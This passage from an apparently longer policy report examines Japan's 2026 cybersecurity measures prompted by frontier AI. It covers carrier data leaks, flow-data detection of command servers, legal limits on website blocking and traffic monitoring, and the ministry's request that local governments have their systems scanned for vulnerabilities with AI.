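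### How much to compel

The autumn's thefts strengthen the case for binding standards. Officials had recommended patches, access controls and monitoring for years, yet the government found basic measures missing in many of the cases. A company also does not bear all the harm its negligence causes, so it is likely to spend too little on prevention, even when a minister asks it to do more. Park24 offered each affected customer 3,000 yen, but customers still face the risk that a criminal will use a copied driving licence. A lawyer who was preparing a lawsuit called the sum insufficient.

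Reporting has a similar problem. Every operator gains from the others' reports, but filing its own brings it mostly embarrassment and work. If reporting is voluntary, each has a reason to wait for someone else to report.

However, voluntary cooperation has a good record of finding out what happened. NICT's analysis team, made up of volunteers from organisations in its cybersecurity programme, identified the attacks on app servers within days of the first official warnings. JPCERT/CC also worked with several organisations to investigate the attackers' servers. People share awkward details more readily with a partner than with an inspector. If companies fear that each admission will lead to a penalty, they may have their lawyers write the reports and leave out whatever the law does not require.

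The government has tried to keep industry's support while it introduces legal duties. Its expert panel on carrying out the 2025 law included people from Japan's main business federation, the chamber of commerce and the electronics industry, and a vice president of the telecoms group NTT, according to the panel's minutes from October 2025. Companies' advice is useful because they know what they can report in the first few hours of an incident, but they also have an interest in loose deadlines.

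Detailed rules can become outdated too, as the advice to patch monthly did. The unified standard partly avoids this because ministries review their plans every year and can change a sector's rules without waiting for the Diet.

Binding rules work best for tasks that are easy to do, quick to check and useful to others, most clearly same-day reporting, but also keeping an up-to-date list of systems. They work less well for tasks that require staff who are hard to find. A town hall with one IT employee cannot monitor its network day and night just because it is ordered to, and if that employee has to prove compliance, they have less time to install patches. Operators like that need shared services or money before a stricter rule can make them safer.

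## Telecoms companies: data protection, traffic monitoring and blocking

Binding rules are easier to justify for a large phone company than for a small town hall, because the company has security staff that the town hall lacks. Phone companies can also help protect banks, hospitals and town halls, since attacks on them cross the companies' networks. During 2026 the ministry convened three groups of experts to consider what phone companies should do to protect themselves and others. Much of the difficulty was legal, because a company that inspects or blocks its customers' traffic may be committing a crime.

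### Carriers hold data and carry attacks

Japan's telecoms law covers many companies besides phone networks, including some that host online shops or send bulk email for other businesses. The ministry counted such companies as carriers when it listed the year's large data leaks in November. These examples come from the list as 日本時事新聞 published it:

| Company | What attackers got into | Reported scale |
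|---|---|---|
| Estore | Service for building and running online shops | About 23.35 million people |
| IDCF | Part of a cloud service | 495 companies and local governments |
| Ymirlink | Email delivery service | About 47.86 million people |
| GMO Internet | Remote desktop service | 26,739 servers |
| Sony Network Communications | Member database of the internet provider So-net | About 2.58 million records |
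| Arara | Email delivery service | Up to 81.32 million records |
| NTT Docomo | Online shop and customer pages | Up to about 300,000 records |

NTT Docomo is by far the largest phone company in the table, but its leak was much smaller than those at the two email delivery companies, which hold the addresses of their clients' customers. A company's revenue or number of staff is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a leak could do.

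Attackers also exploited a vulnerability in an email system that KDDI, another big phone company, supplied to internet providers. The IDs and passwords of 7.62 million users leaked. On 29 July the ministry responded with administrative guidance, a formal request to improve. It had never imposed a formal sanction on a carrier over unauthorised access, according to its November paper.

Carriers' networks also carry attacks aimed at others. NICT, the research institute the ministry invited to the May meeting, counted about 2.5 million attack-related packets for each internet address it monitored in 2025, or roughly one every 13 seconds. That was ten times the figure for 2015.

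A carrier can see parts of this traffic that a victim cannot. Attackers often take over other people's computers and devices, known as bots, and direct them from a command-and-control server. A bank under attack sees only the bots that contact it, while a carrier may see thousands of bots contacting the same command-and-control server, possibly before the attack begins.

Large carriers have struggled to protect their own systems. In November, SoftBank Corp. president Junichi Miyakawa said that people could not keep up manually with the surge in attacks and described exhaustion from endless patching, according to ITmedia NEWS. Less than five months earlier, SoftBank had helped launch a service that repairs other companies' vulnerabilities.

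### What the secrecy of communications forbids

Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and Article 4 of the Telecommunications Business Act forbids anyone to violate that secrecy for communications a carrier is handling. A carrier's employee who does so faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 2 million yen. For anyone else, the maximum is two years or 1 million yen, according to 日本時事新聞.

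The rule protects the words of a message and also who contacts whom, and when. A carrier has to read a packet's address to deliver it, and that is a lawful part of its business. It needs a separate justification to use the address to decide whether a customer may reach a website.

There are four main justifications:

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| The user consents | A carrier cuts the connection between a customer's infected computer and a command-and-control server |
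| Another law allows it | Police intercept calls under the wiretapping law |
| Legitimate business (Article 35 of the Penal Code) | A carrier traces the source of an attack on its own equipment |
| Necessity (Article 37 of the Penal Code) | A provider tells the police about a message announcing a suicide |

Necessity excuses an act that was the only way to avert a present danger, provided that it did no more harm than it prevented. In its *第一次とりまとめ* (2014), an earlier ministry research group concluded that measures a carrier applies all the time may lack the urgency that necessity requires, so the carrier should instead judge whether they qualify as legitimate business.

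The 2014 group did not normally accept a general clause in a customer's contract as valid consent. The ministry later relaxed this rule for connections to command-and-control servers, on conditions that included letting customers withdraw their consent at any time. It also allowed carriers to suspend an internet account that someone other than the customer was misusing, and to identify and warn the owners of vulnerable routers, according to a summary by the ministry (総務省).

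Carriers turn these decisions into working rules in a joint guideline, *電気通信事業者におけるサイバー攻撃等への対処と通信の秘密に関するガイドライン*. Four telecoms associations wrote the first edition in 2007. The sixth dates from December 2021, more than four years before Anthropic announced Mythos. An engineer who wants to try a new defence has to find it in the guideline or ask a lawyer whether it resembles one already listed. This protects customers from improvised surveillance but can also delay a harmless and useful measure.

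### The study group on sophisticated attacks

The study group on sophisticated and complex cyberattacks, which the ministry had announced on 8 May 2026, first met on 29 May. According to its terms of reference, the group was to consider effective measures against such attacks and cooperation between those who have to carry out the measures. Its nine members include the law professors Motoki Shizume (chair) and Joji Shishido (deputy chair), two practising lawyers, security specialists and a representative of the Housewives Association, a consumers' group.

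No carrier has a seat, although telecoms associations attend as observers. NTT, NTT Docomo Business, KDDI and SoftBank gave evidence on 12 June. The ministry's staff summarised the discussion in July, in *中間論点整理* (2026), where they gave Claude Mythos Preview as an example of a new threat. They organised the work around three questions:

- What role can carriers play in cybersecurity, given that they run the infrastructure that attacks travel over?
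- How should carriers, security companies and public bodies work together?
- What should users do to protect themselves?

One carrier said the answers depend on a carrier's role. A carrier that only transports data has a duty to keep the service running, while one that supports society's digital infrastructure might also be expected to look for early signs of attacks and protect people beyond its own network. Carriers told the group that they wanted to protect their users but needed to know what they could do in each situation.

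#### Finding the attackers' servers

The most developed idea is for carriers to analyse flow data, the records of the addresses, port numbers (which indicate the type of service) and times of communications. The secrecy rule still covers these records, although they do not include the text of messages. A ministry research group's *第四次とりまとめの概要* (2021) dealt with collecting and analysing flow data when no attack is under way.

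The ministry has since tested the method. ICT-ISAC, through which carriers and other IT companies share security information, describes the steps in *電気通信事業者におけるフロー情報分析によるC&Cサーバ検知及び共有に関する調査*.

1. NTT Communications, NTT East and KDDI search their flow data for unknown command-and-control servers.
2. A project team combines the results and estimates how many bots each server directs.
3. A group that includes 14 carriers receives the list and compares it with its own data.
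4. The carriers report what they found, and the team improves the method.

At the study group's hearings, a carrier in the trial explained that it analysed flow data to protect its own equipment. It also wanted to use the list in security services for its customers and give it to security companies. The legal difficulty is with these additional uses. Protecting its own network is plainly part of a carrier's business, but protecting a customer's computer is less clearly so, because the customer is responsible for everything on their side of the connection.

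A shared list could help most where security staff are scarce. A small hospital cannot discover an attacker's server in another country, but its internet provider could warn it that one of its computers had contacted such a server, possibly before the attackers locked the hospital's files. Members of the group also doubted that leaving security beyond the connection point to users was realistic, since a hijacked device harms other people too.

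However, carriers have to analyse records of many innocent people's communications to find a few attackers, and even an accurate method can flag more innocent servers than attackers' servers. Suppose carriers examine 10 million servers, of which 1,000 belong to attackers. A method that catches 90% of the attackers' servers and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others would list 900 attackers' servers and about 1,000 innocent ones, so more than half the list would be wrong. That may be acceptable if staff investigate each entry, but not if every carrier automatically cuts off every server on the list.

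The figures are invented, but they show why the trial's checks matter. A security monitoring company was also unsure which network data would be useful to it and whether the benefit would justify the cost. One member of the group proposed that sharing be conditional on limits on who receives the data and why, rules on deleting or altering it, and some openness about what recipients do with it. With those conditions, the case for sharing seems good, since a list of suspicious servers reveals much less about customers than the flow data used to compile it.

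Members also warned that a scheme that depends on goodwill would not last as it grew, and wanted carriers to be able to earn money from security work. That probably means higher charges or paid security services, and paid services would leave out some of the customers who most need help.

#### Home devices that hide attackers

The group also worked on insecure connected devices in people's homes. Some are boxes that promise free television from Japan and abroad. While the buyer watches television, an attacker uses the box as a residential proxy, relaying traffic through it so that the traffic appears to a bank to come from a customer in a Japanese household.

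In the July summary, officials estimated that Japan had tens of thousands of these devices. They cited an estimate of about 3 billion yen in losses from related internet banking fraud in 2024, and reports that criminals had used the devices to break into brokerage accounts.

NOTICE, a project that searches the internet for vulnerable equipment so that providers can warn the owners, cannot detect these devices because they sit behind the home's router. A carrier might notice a device contacting its command-and-control server, which is another reason for the interest in flow data.

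The group discussed draft recommendations on residential proxies on 17 July. The ministry later proposed that internet providers warn affected customers, according to the headline of an October article listed by 日本時事新聞. In December 2024, Germany's cybersecurity agency had similarly asked internet providers to notify customers whose devices carried the Badbox malware.

Warnings interfere little with people's communications, but they may not work. A participant told the group that owners of vulnerable devices often did nothing after a warning. They have little reason to act, because a device such as a television still works and the attack harms someone else. Other suggestions were to act against the sale of such devices and to test the effect of filtering traffic between them and the attackers' servers. Filtering does not depend on the owner's cooperation, but it raises the secrecy problem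 again. One member therefore suggested that users agree in advance to accept some risk of mistaken filtering.

In November the minister, Hisayuki Fujii, said that the ministry would decide on its measures against hijacked devices in Japan by the end of the year. The measures would draw on the abilities of carriers and NICT.

### Rules for large carriers and support for small ones

The autumn's data thefts led the ministry to set up another panel, on data protection and security in telecoms in the era of frontier AI (the most capable AI models). It first met on 22 October. At its second meeting, on 19 November, officials presented a draft list of issues subtitled "toward a drastic strengthening of cyber defence by telecoms carriers". 日本時事新聞 describes the draft, in which officials phrased each idea as a question because nothing had been decided.

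Officials proposed binding rules to ensure that large carriers take security measures, and support to enable small and medium-sized carriers to take such measures too. The measures include testing for vulnerabilities, several layers of defence, and supervision of contractors and their subcontractors. A carrier would keep primary responsibility for its service even when another company runs part of it. Officials also wanted the telecoms industry to act before other industries, starting with whatever it could do soonest.

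Under the draft, carriers should carry out basic measures thoroughly where AI only makes familiar attacks more numerous. Where the most capable models change the nature of the risk, carriers should act before an attack, for example by using AI to search for vulnerabilities themselves. Such early action is hard to put into a regulation. Members warned that technical standards would soon become outdated, and that a carrier could meet them all without being safe.

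The leaks are a good argument for binding rules. Tens of millions of people cannot check how an email delivery company stores their addresses, and most did not choose the company. A guideline does not protect a careful carrier from a competitor that saves money by ignoring it. Distinguishing between large and small companies also spares a local cable company paperwork it lacks the staff to complete.

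However, the ministry's definition of "large" matters, because a threshold based on revenue or subscriber numbers could miss a modest company that sends email to 80 million people. Officials mentioned risk and the importance of a service as well as size. As a starting point, they suggested the existing rules on "specified user information", which require carriers with very many users to manage those users' data safely. But people who receive an email from a shop may not count as users of the company that delivers it.

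Companies may also object to overlapping laws. When the ministry was preparing the rules on user information, some operators complained of double regulation because the personal information law already covered much of the same data. In *電気通信事業者等からのヒアリング結果* (2021), officials replied that they wanted users to be able to rely on telecoms services, including users whom a company knows only by a login name, and that they were not trying to protect privacy as such. The distinction makes sense in law, but it does little to help a security team that has to report the same leak to two authorities in two formats.

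#### Rakuten Mobile wants products tested before sale

Rakuten Mobile, one of Japan's four national mobile carriers, told the panel that frontier AI had given attackers a marked advantage. It asked the government to require AI vulnerability tests on key products before release. Alternatively, it suggested certifying products and having operators of essential infrastructure install certified ones. It also raised the possibility of rules to ensure buyers know which components a product contains.

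These ideas would put more of the work on the makers, who are best placed to do it. Small carriers would especially benefit, because they could choose a certified product without testing it themselves.

A certificate can become outdated quickly, though, because a better model may find flaws three months later in a product that passed a test with an earlier one. A requirement to keep testing products after their release would deal with this better than a single certificate. Slow tests could also delay new equipment in Japan, since many makers are foreign and some might sell it elsewhere first.

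Rakuten Mobile was more cautious about duties for carriers. It asked the ministry to consider how detailed the duties should be, whether they would fit existing guidelines and what they were meant to achieve. These questions are reasonable, although carriers can more easily support strict rules for their suppliers than for themselves.

#### LY Corporation wants to be able to stop a service

LY Corporation runs the LINE messaging app and Yahoo! Japan. It asked for rules under which an operator could decide to halt its own service to prevent an attack from spreading, which it called a "defensive stop". Its other requests included:

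- clearer responsibility for suppliers of commercial software, and help with checking and repairing open-source software;
- more credit for measures such as encryption that make leaked data hard to misuse;
- duties to report leaks and notify users that depend on the actual danger;
- arrangements that encourage victims to investigate attacks and share what they learn;
- faster screening of security equipment under the Economic Security Promotion Act, or permission to install it first and notify the government afterwards.

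The last request addresses a conflict between two security policies. The usual 30-day screening is a long time to wait for a defensive tool if attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours. An exemption would need narrow conditions, because security products often have deep access to a network, which makes them a good place to hide a back door.

Setting different duties for less dangerous leaks could make notifications more useful, since people who receive many trivial warnings may ignore a serious one. But the company would often be the first to judge how dangerous its own leak was, and it has an interest in rating the danger as low.

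GMO Internet's response to an attack in October shows why a company might want a right to stop service. On the 21st, it shut down servers one after another and announced the intrusion. A shutdown can save data that attackers have not yet reached, but customers lose a service they may need for their work. If a messaging app or mobile network shut down, calls for help might not get through. Without clear rules, managers may hesitate because they could be blamed for an outage they caused deliberately.

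Officials included temporary suspension in the draft, but wanted to examine carefully when a carrier could use it, how much the carrier could suspend and what it would have to tell the public. The panel planned to discuss an interim report in January 2027 and to finish in the summer. Carriers would benefit from an early answer on defensive suspensions, since they would have no time to settle the question during an attack.

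### The request to block the GMO attackers' site

The attack on GMO Internet also revived an old dispute about blocking websites. On 27 October 2026, a site that apparently belonged to the attackers displayed information about GMO's customers. The same day, the ministry wrote to four telecoms associations asking them to have their members block the site. Hayashi had also used associations to reach carriers in May, but in October the ministry wanted carriers to block a site, which could be a crime.

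*総務省、GMO攻撃者サイトの「ブロッキング」を通信各社に要請* (林, 2026) gathers the Japanese press reports on the ministry's request that carriers block the GMO attacker's site. The ministry justified the request by citing the incident's effect on society and a realistic danger that people would misuse the data. An executive at a large carrier said it was difficult to decide whether to comply. The carriers did not disclose whether they had blocked anything.

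On 28 October GMO confirmed that the domain names of the site and its copies no longer worked. The newspaper Nikkei concluded that the site had not been blocked, because it was already unavailable. Fujii later declined to confirm the request, since the case was still in progress.

Blocking usually works through the domain name system, which translates a site's name into the numerical address of a server. When a customer looks up a name, the provider's equipment checks it against a block list and, if it is listed, shows a warning page instead of the site. To stop the few customers who try to visit a blocked site, the provider has to check every customer's lookups. The ministry therefore regards blocking as a violation of the secrecy of communications that needs a legal justification.

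Japan has considered such justifications before:

| Target | What happened |
|---|---|
| Child abuse images | In 2008 a ministry panel accepted necessity as a justification, and providers block the sites voluntarily |
| Pirated manga | In 2018 some providers announced voluntary blocking, then gave up after visits to the sites fell and they in effect lost in court |
| Online casinos | In 2026 a ministry panel concluded that blocking would need a basis in law, and discussions continue |

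### Can necessity justify blocking?

The emergency package of 6 November included an urgent study of blocking and its legal problems. On 10 November, Fujii announced a working group under the panel on frontier AI, and the group first met on 20 November. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Set Up Expert Panel on Website Blocking* (2026), the group was to consist mainly of experts in constitutional and criminal law. The ministry proposed four law professors and an engineering professor as members. One of them, Masahiro Sogabe, had chaired the panel on online casinos. Shishido is also deputy chair of the study group on sophisticated attacks.

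At the first meeting, the ministry's secretariat suggested that necessity might sometimes permit carriers to block a site. This would require an urgent need to protect people's rights and a high risk that the harm would otherwise spread. The secretariat gave several possible cases: a site that distributes illegal information or malware and violates many people's rights, a threat to essential services (such as a loss of confidence in banks), and an intrusion deep into a major carrier's infrastructure.

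The secretariat argued that AI had widened the gap between attackers and defenders, because almost anyone could now attack efficiently and on a large scale, while carriers had to respect ethical limits and had limited staff and machines. The secretariat called this an emergency in which criminals were in effect holding the whole nation hostage.

The secretariat uses the voluntary blocking of child abuse images as its model. Reports of sites come from a hotline that works for the police and from other sources. A private body, the Internet Content Safety Association, has doctors and lawyers judge the images and checks that the site is still online. It then sends a list of sites to internet providers and search companies. The association also publishes information on the blocking and hears objections from site owners.

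For stolen data, the group still has to settle who would start the process and how far the state should be involved. It also has to decide who would judge a site, whether carriers must wait for attempts to delete it, and who would review the decision afterwards. The secretariat did not rule out a law once there was enough experience to define the types of case.

Speed is the best reason to use necessity. A site can expose thousands of people's identity documents within hours, and nobody can make copied data secret again. The Diet cannot pass a law in that time. If carriers, officials and lawyers agree on a procedure beforehand, they can also decide more carefully than a carrier executive who has to answer a request overnight.

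The suggestion is nevertheless hard to reconcile with the report on online casinos, which another ministry panel had completed only four months earlier. That panel did not think it appropriate for providers to block sites voluntarily on the basis of a legal interpretation. It required that less restrictive measures come first, that blocking be effective, and that its benefits be in proportion to the rights it restricts. In both cases a provider checks the lookups of all its customers, though there is some reason to treat them differently, because a casino is a continuing problem and a data leak can be an emergency.

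In its 2025 comments on the casino panel's interim paper, the Japan Internet Providers Association agreed that other methods should take priority and that any blocking needed a legal basis, to give providers legal certainty. A provider that acts on grounds of necessity takes the legal risk, even if the government asked it to act. If a court later finds that the danger was not serious enough, the ministry's letter may not protect the provider's staff.

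The GMO case is a weak example for supporters of blocking, because necessity requires that there was no less harmful way to avert the danger, and the site's domain stopped working one day after the ministry's request. Suspending a domain affects only that site and does not require providers to check every customer. However, it is not a complete solution. In 2012 an advisory committee to ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide, urged caution about such measures because users could easily get around them and they had little long-term effect.

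Blocking through the domain name system has the same weakness. A user can switch to a foreign lookup service in a minute, and a fraudster who wants the stolen data is more likely to know how than a curious teenager. Blocking would therefore limit gossip and casual copying more than it would limit organised fraud. It would still be of some help to victims whose neighbours might otherwise look up their records.

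CircleID's *Japan Weighs ISP Blocking of Websites Publishing Stolen Personal Data* reports that experts at the first meeting also had doubts. They warned against treating blocking as a complete solution and questioned whether its benefits would meet expectations. The group is also considering domain suspension and the removal of sites by hosting companies. The phone news site すまほん!! questioned what the government would add to the list next if it extended an exception for child abuse images to stolen data.

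The evidence so far supports a reasonable case for preparing a narrow emergency procedure, with a short time limit on each block and an independent review afterwards. A permanent block list would be much harder to defend as a response to a present danger and would need a law. The working group planned about three meetings in 2026 and an interim report early in 2027. Fujii expected the final report during 2027, so carriers could face another request like the one in October before they have an answer.

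#### Blocking attackers instead of websites

Masatoshi Kumagai, the head of GMO Internet Group, wants carriers to stop attacks before they reach their targets. On 2 November he spoke of detecting "bad" foreign internet addresses and having carriers cut them off immediately. His group announced the plan as Cyber Aegis on 27 November, with a public dashboard of observed attacks, and intends to give away security software, according to 日本時事新聞's *GMO「サイバー・イージス構想」発表* (2026).

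Carriers are already allowed to do something similar when attackers use lookups to flood a target with traffic. They may drop those lookups because such floods threaten the network itself. A wider system could protect small companies that have no security staff. But many innocent customers can share one address at a cloud company, so blocking an attacker's address could cut them off too. Attackers could also evade the system by using residential proxies, which would make their traffic arrive from a Japanese home. Kumagai's plan would work best against crude, high-volume attacks and much less well against a careful intruder.

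### What traffic data the government may analyse

Under the proposals so far, carriers would inspect or stop traffic. The 2025 law on cyber response capability gives the government itself access to some data about communications, under rules that have to take effect by November 2027. It permits the analysis of traffic that crosses Japan's borders:

| Route | Example | Can the government keep data for analysis? |
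|---|---|---|
| From abroad to Japan | A foreign server probes a railway's computers | Yes |
| From abroad to abroad, through Japan | Attackers in one country send commands to another over a cable that lands in Japan | Yes |
| From Japan to abroad | An infected office computer reports to a foreign server | Yes, if there is reason to suspect an attack |
| Within Japan | A hijacked television box in Osaka attacks a company in Tokyo | No |

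The government can obtain the data in two ways. An infrastructure company, such as a railway or power company, can agree to share data about its own communications, and the government must notify a new independent oversight commission of the agreement. The government can also have data copied from equipment that connects Japan with other countries and sent to government systems, but it needs the commission's prior approval.

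As 日本時事新聞 explains from the text of the law, the data then go through several steps:

1. Software selects data that meet at least two conditions, such as an address connected with an attack or a command that attackers use. Nobody looks at the data at this stage.
2. The government deletes everything else immediately.
3. It replaces details that could identify a person, such as an email address, with a code.

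These safeguards matter because the government, unlike a carrier, can prosecute people. Requiring two conditions reduces the number of innocent communications that officials keep, but cannot ensure that they keep none. Its effect depends on how precise the conditions are, and these had not been tried when politicians began to discuss extending the law.

#### The debate on domestic communications

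The government and the ruling parties began discussing in earnest on 9 November whether to extend cyberdefence monitoring to communications within Japan. Ruling party members argued that data on foreign traffic were not enough to prevent attacks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (2026). Three days earlier, Takaichi had asked for better information collection but not specified domestic communications.

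The television box in Osaka illustrates the argument. An attacker abroad orders it to attack the company in Tokyo. The law lets the government analyse the order, which comes from abroad, but not the attack, which stays within Japan. If the attacker rents a server in Japan to send the orders, the government can no longer see much of the operation.

Police figures cannot show how much the government misses. Police reported that 99.4% of the attack-related traffic they observed in 2025 came from foreign addresses, which may make this problem look minor because the figure counts packets, including vast numbers of automated probes of unused addresses. A single intruder who uses a Japanese home as a relay adds very little to the count and may do far more damage than those probes.

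The case against the extension is also strong. Most people's daily communications with their bank, doctor or family may never leave the country, so the change would expose much more intimate communications to automated searches. The Diet passed the 2025 law with monitoring limited to foreign-related traffic. Removing that limit before the system starts would mean asking people to trust safeguards that nobody has seen working.

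Toshiharu Furukawa, the cybersecurity minister, said on 10 November that the government was only starting to consider how to approach the question. He said that even covering traffic from abroad had raised many issues, and that the practical problems of that system were still unknown. He also mentioned the alternative of bringing more companies into the public-private council, where members share information about attacks. They can do this without any new inspection of the public's communications, but they can report only what they notice, so the council would not learn of an attack that every victim had missed.

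Furukawa did not say whether the government would present a bill in 2027. 日本時事新聞 argued that a lack of experience was no excuse for having no plan, and wanted the government to publish its proposed rules for approving the collection of domestic data and for selecting and deleting the data. Waiting would also delay the analysis of domestic traffic. The 2025 law allowed up to two and a half years of preparation before its rules on traffic data take effect. If the Diet waited for some experience, amended the law in mid-2028 and allowed the same preparation time, the analysis might not begin until around the end of 2030.

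## Local governments: scanning and repairing town hall systems

Many town halls lack the staff and money to protect their data, whereas telecoms companies mostly wanted to know what the law allowed them to do. Japan's 47 prefectures and more than 1,700 municipalities keep resident, tax and welfare records, and residents cannot choose who looks after these records unless they move house. On 6 November 2026 the ministry asked every local government to have its systems checked for vulnerabilities with AI and to repair the faults. By early December the ministry had decided who would do most of this work but had not settled who would pay for part of it.

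### Nearly all have a policy, but few have had a scan

A working group set up by the ministry published survey results in *地方公共団体におけるサイバーセキュリティに関する支援策及び実効性確保の検討に係るワーキンググループ 報告書* (2026). They describe local governments at the end of October 2025, about five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview:

| Measure | Share of local governments |
|---|---|
| Written security policy | 98.9% |
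| Chief information security officer | 95.8% |
| Security training for staff | 90.7% |
| Access logs collected and regularly checked on systems with sensitive data | 49.0% |
| Incident drills | 44.3% |
| Highly sensitive data stored in encrypted form | 25.0% |
| Vulnerability scan within the past three years | 20.2% |
| Audit by an outside organisation | 19.7% |

Local governments can appoint a security officer quickly, but they also need staff to read the logs every week, and they usually have to pay a contractor for scans and audits. In the same survey, 71.2% of local governments said they were short of security staff, and 61.6% mentioned the cost of buying and maintaining security products. Handovers were a problem for 65.0%, because local governments regularly move employees between departments, and someone who has learned the network may be moved within a year. The working group suggested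 longer postings and a career path for security staff.

Training will help only slowly. According to its slides on local government security, the ministry planned two two-week courses for autumn 2026 at its college for local officials. Each would have about 50 places, so together they would offer roughly one place for every 17 or 18 local governments.

Despite these gaps, the working group knew of no outside attack that had caused a long outage or a large leak in local governments' most sensitive systems since they adopted their current network design. This record covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and half of local governments did not regularly check their access logs.

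Leaks have mostly happened outside town hall systems, so a town can lose residents' data even if it runs its own network well. The working group mentioned misdirected emails, lost storage devices and attacks on contractors. Two of the companies attacked in the autumn, Arcadia and IDCF, also worked for local governments.

### How town hall networks are divided

Local governments divide their systems into three parts. The ministry asked for this design after a leak at the Japan Pension Service in 2015.

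| Part | What it is for | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| My Number systems | Resident records and other work that uses the national identity number | No connection to the internet, and settings that stop staff from copying data off the computers |
| LGWAN systems | Internal administration and exchanges with other government bodies | Separation from the part that uses the internet |
| Internet systems | Websites, online forms and outside email | Monitoring and filtering by a security service that the prefecture provides |

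LGWAN is a closed network that connects local governments with each other and with central government. The Japan Agency for Local Authority Information Systems (J-LIS), which provides local governments with shared computing services, runs the network and distributes operating system and antivirus updates inside it. Distributing updates this way makes it easier to patch isolated computers.

The shared security services, known as security clouds, have covered every prefecture since July 2017. A prefecture and its municipalities send their internet traffic through one place, where specialists watch for attacks, so a village gets much the same monitoring as a city. Six prefectures in the Tohoku region bought theirs jointly with Niigata to save money.

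The ministry credits the security clouds with stopping more than 99% of attacks. Many of those were probably automated probes, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the clouds stop skilled intruders. Outside experts who reviewed the spending on 30 June called serious incidents a very important measure of success, but wanted the ministry to consider others, such as how much each prefecture's security had improved. They also warned against letting gaps develop between prefectures as they buy replacements.

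Prefectures are already replacing their security clouds. The clouds need renewal about every five years, and all prefectures are due to finish the current round in fiscal 2026 and 2027, according to the ministry's briefing for the review. Some prefectures will therefore be replacing their main defence against attacks from the internet while they help towns scan their other systems.

### Why separation does not make the systems safe

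Network separation makes it hard for an attacker on the internet to reach resident records directly. It does not protect the systems that a town has to put on the internet, which also collect personal data. A parent who applies online for a nursery place may enter an address, an income and a child's health problems. If the form has a flaw, an attacker may be able to read such applications without entering the internal networks.

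The separation has also become less strict. In December 2020 the ministry began allowing local governments to put employees' work computers in the internet part if they adopted stronger protection. In October 2024 it set out how work computers could use certain cloud services over the internet, such as those for video meetings. Both changes made sense for employees who need modern software, but each added a path that somebody has to configure correctly and monitor.

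Separation also helps less against an intruder who enters through an employee's account or a contractor's connection. The working group found that local governments were weaker at limiting the damage after a break-in than at preventing one.

In 2023 the government promised a fundamental review of the three-part design. The Digital Agency has been running trials, and the ministry plans to have several local governments build a shared system on zero-trust principles. Until the government decides, towns have to maintain the old design and prepare for a new one without being able to tell suppliers what it will require.

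### A legal duty without much detail

Local governments already had a general legal duty to protect their systems when Hayashi met the operators in May. An amendment to the Local Autonomy Act that took effect on 1 April 2026 requires them to adopt a cybersecurity policy and take the necessary measures. Before then, they decided for themselves how far to follow the ministry's security guidelines, which were only technical advice.

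On 26 June 2026, the ministry issued rules that set out what "necessary measures" means, effective 1 July 2027. The working group had proposed rules covering eight areas, including staff, technical protection, contractors and audits, in broad terms such as "appropriate" access control. It argued that a ministry could use such rules to explain an existing legal duty but not to create a new one. It therefore wanted to leave specific methods, which change quickly, in the guidelines.

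This division is reasonable, but it leaves mayors with a duty to manage vulnerabilities and no legal deadline for doing so. The working group also proposed that the ministry or outside bodies audit local governments regularly. It wanted the ministry to replace its survey spreadsheets with an online system that fills in last year's answers, so employees spend less time on reports.

Mythos added urgency to this slower reform. In slides for a hearing on 27 July, the ministry cited the model as a reason for local governments to keep track of their equipment and deal with vulnerabilities. It had asked all of them to check their own vulnerability management by the end of that month. In August it called for tighter control of risks from suppliers, according to MLex's *Japan asks local governments to strengthen AI cyberdefenses* (2026).

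### What the ministry asked for on 6 November

The ministry requested AI scans on the day ministers approved the emergency package. According to 日本時事新聞, the ministry reasoned in its papers that attackers can use AI to try every possible weakness, so defenders have to search their own systems first.

The request covers all local governments, with the emphasis on web systems that anyone can reach from the internet. The ministry suggested two methods:

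- In a source code scan, AI reads the instructions that make up a program. It lists possible weaknesses and the parts of the system they could affect, then judges whether an attack would work.
- In what the ministry calls a frontier AI test, AI starts where a member of the public would, for example at an online application form, and looks for a way in.

A source code scan can find flaws that no outsider has found, but it requires the code, which the company that wrote the program may not want to hand over. A frontier AI test doesn't need the code and shows more directly what an attacker could do. However, it can miss flaws that the AI doesn't reach, and a careless test could disrupt a live service. A town would be wise to test a copy of the system, or at least to avoid busy periods such as the week when residents file their tax returns.

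The work is divided as follows:

| Question | System that the town runs | System that a supplier runs for the town |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the scan? | The town | The supplier |
| Who scans? | A specialist contractor | A specialist contractor |
| Who repairs? | The town's maintenance company or the scanning contractor | The supplier or the scanning contractor |
| Who pays for the scan? | Not stated | Not stated |

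日本時事新聞 found no answer to the last question in the ministry's papers or in the published summary of the discussion, and it reports no deadline for the scans. Both gaps matter most for systems that suppliers run. A supplier may argue that its contract does not cover an AI scan and bill the town for one. The town may reply that it had already paid for a safe product. Neither side is likely to have considered the question when signing a ten-year-old contract.

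A town that adopted its budget in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, also has to pay for a scan by cutting other spending or asking its assembly for more money. A firm deadline would have put pressure on slow towns, but it might also have sent hundreds of them to the same few contractors at once.

### How a town gets help

The ministry set up a local government cybersecurity support team to help with the scans. It mainly provides a contact desk and puts towns in touch with private contractors and advisers. The ministry compared the contractors' role to a similar scheme at the economy ministry.

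The contractors give technical advice to local governments and their suppliers, scan particular systems and help fix the problems they find. The team's website lists their services, and the ministry last updated the list on 20 November. A town may also use a suitable contractor not on the list. This is useful if it already works with a good local firm, but an inexperienced employee then has to judge whether that firm is competent.

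The advisers deal with the decisions that come before a scan, such as which systems to examine and whom to hire. On 13 November the ministry was still arranging this part and named three sources of advisers. The website later offered two of them:

- Prefectures keep pools of digital specialists for their municipalities. A town applies to the department in charge of digital services at its prefecture.
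- The ministry and the Japan Finance Organization for Municipalities, a lender owned by local governments, jointly send out advisers. A town picks a security specialist from a published list and applies through the lender. The ministry told the July hearing that this service was free.

A town with one IT employee would therefore start by listing its public websites and forms and finding out who runs each one. It could then ask an adviser which to scan first, order scans of the systems it runs itself and press its suppliers to order scans of the rest. After the repairs, somebody should check that the service still works and the vulnerability is fixed. The support team makes several of these steps easier, but the employee still has to organise all of them.

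The working group warned that outside experts who do not know a town's network and routines often cannot give it what it needs, and preferred ongoing support. Hiroshima Prefecture comes closer to this by recruiting digital specialists together with its municipalities and lending them to those that want them, so the same person can get to know several town halls.

### A national system for weekly scans

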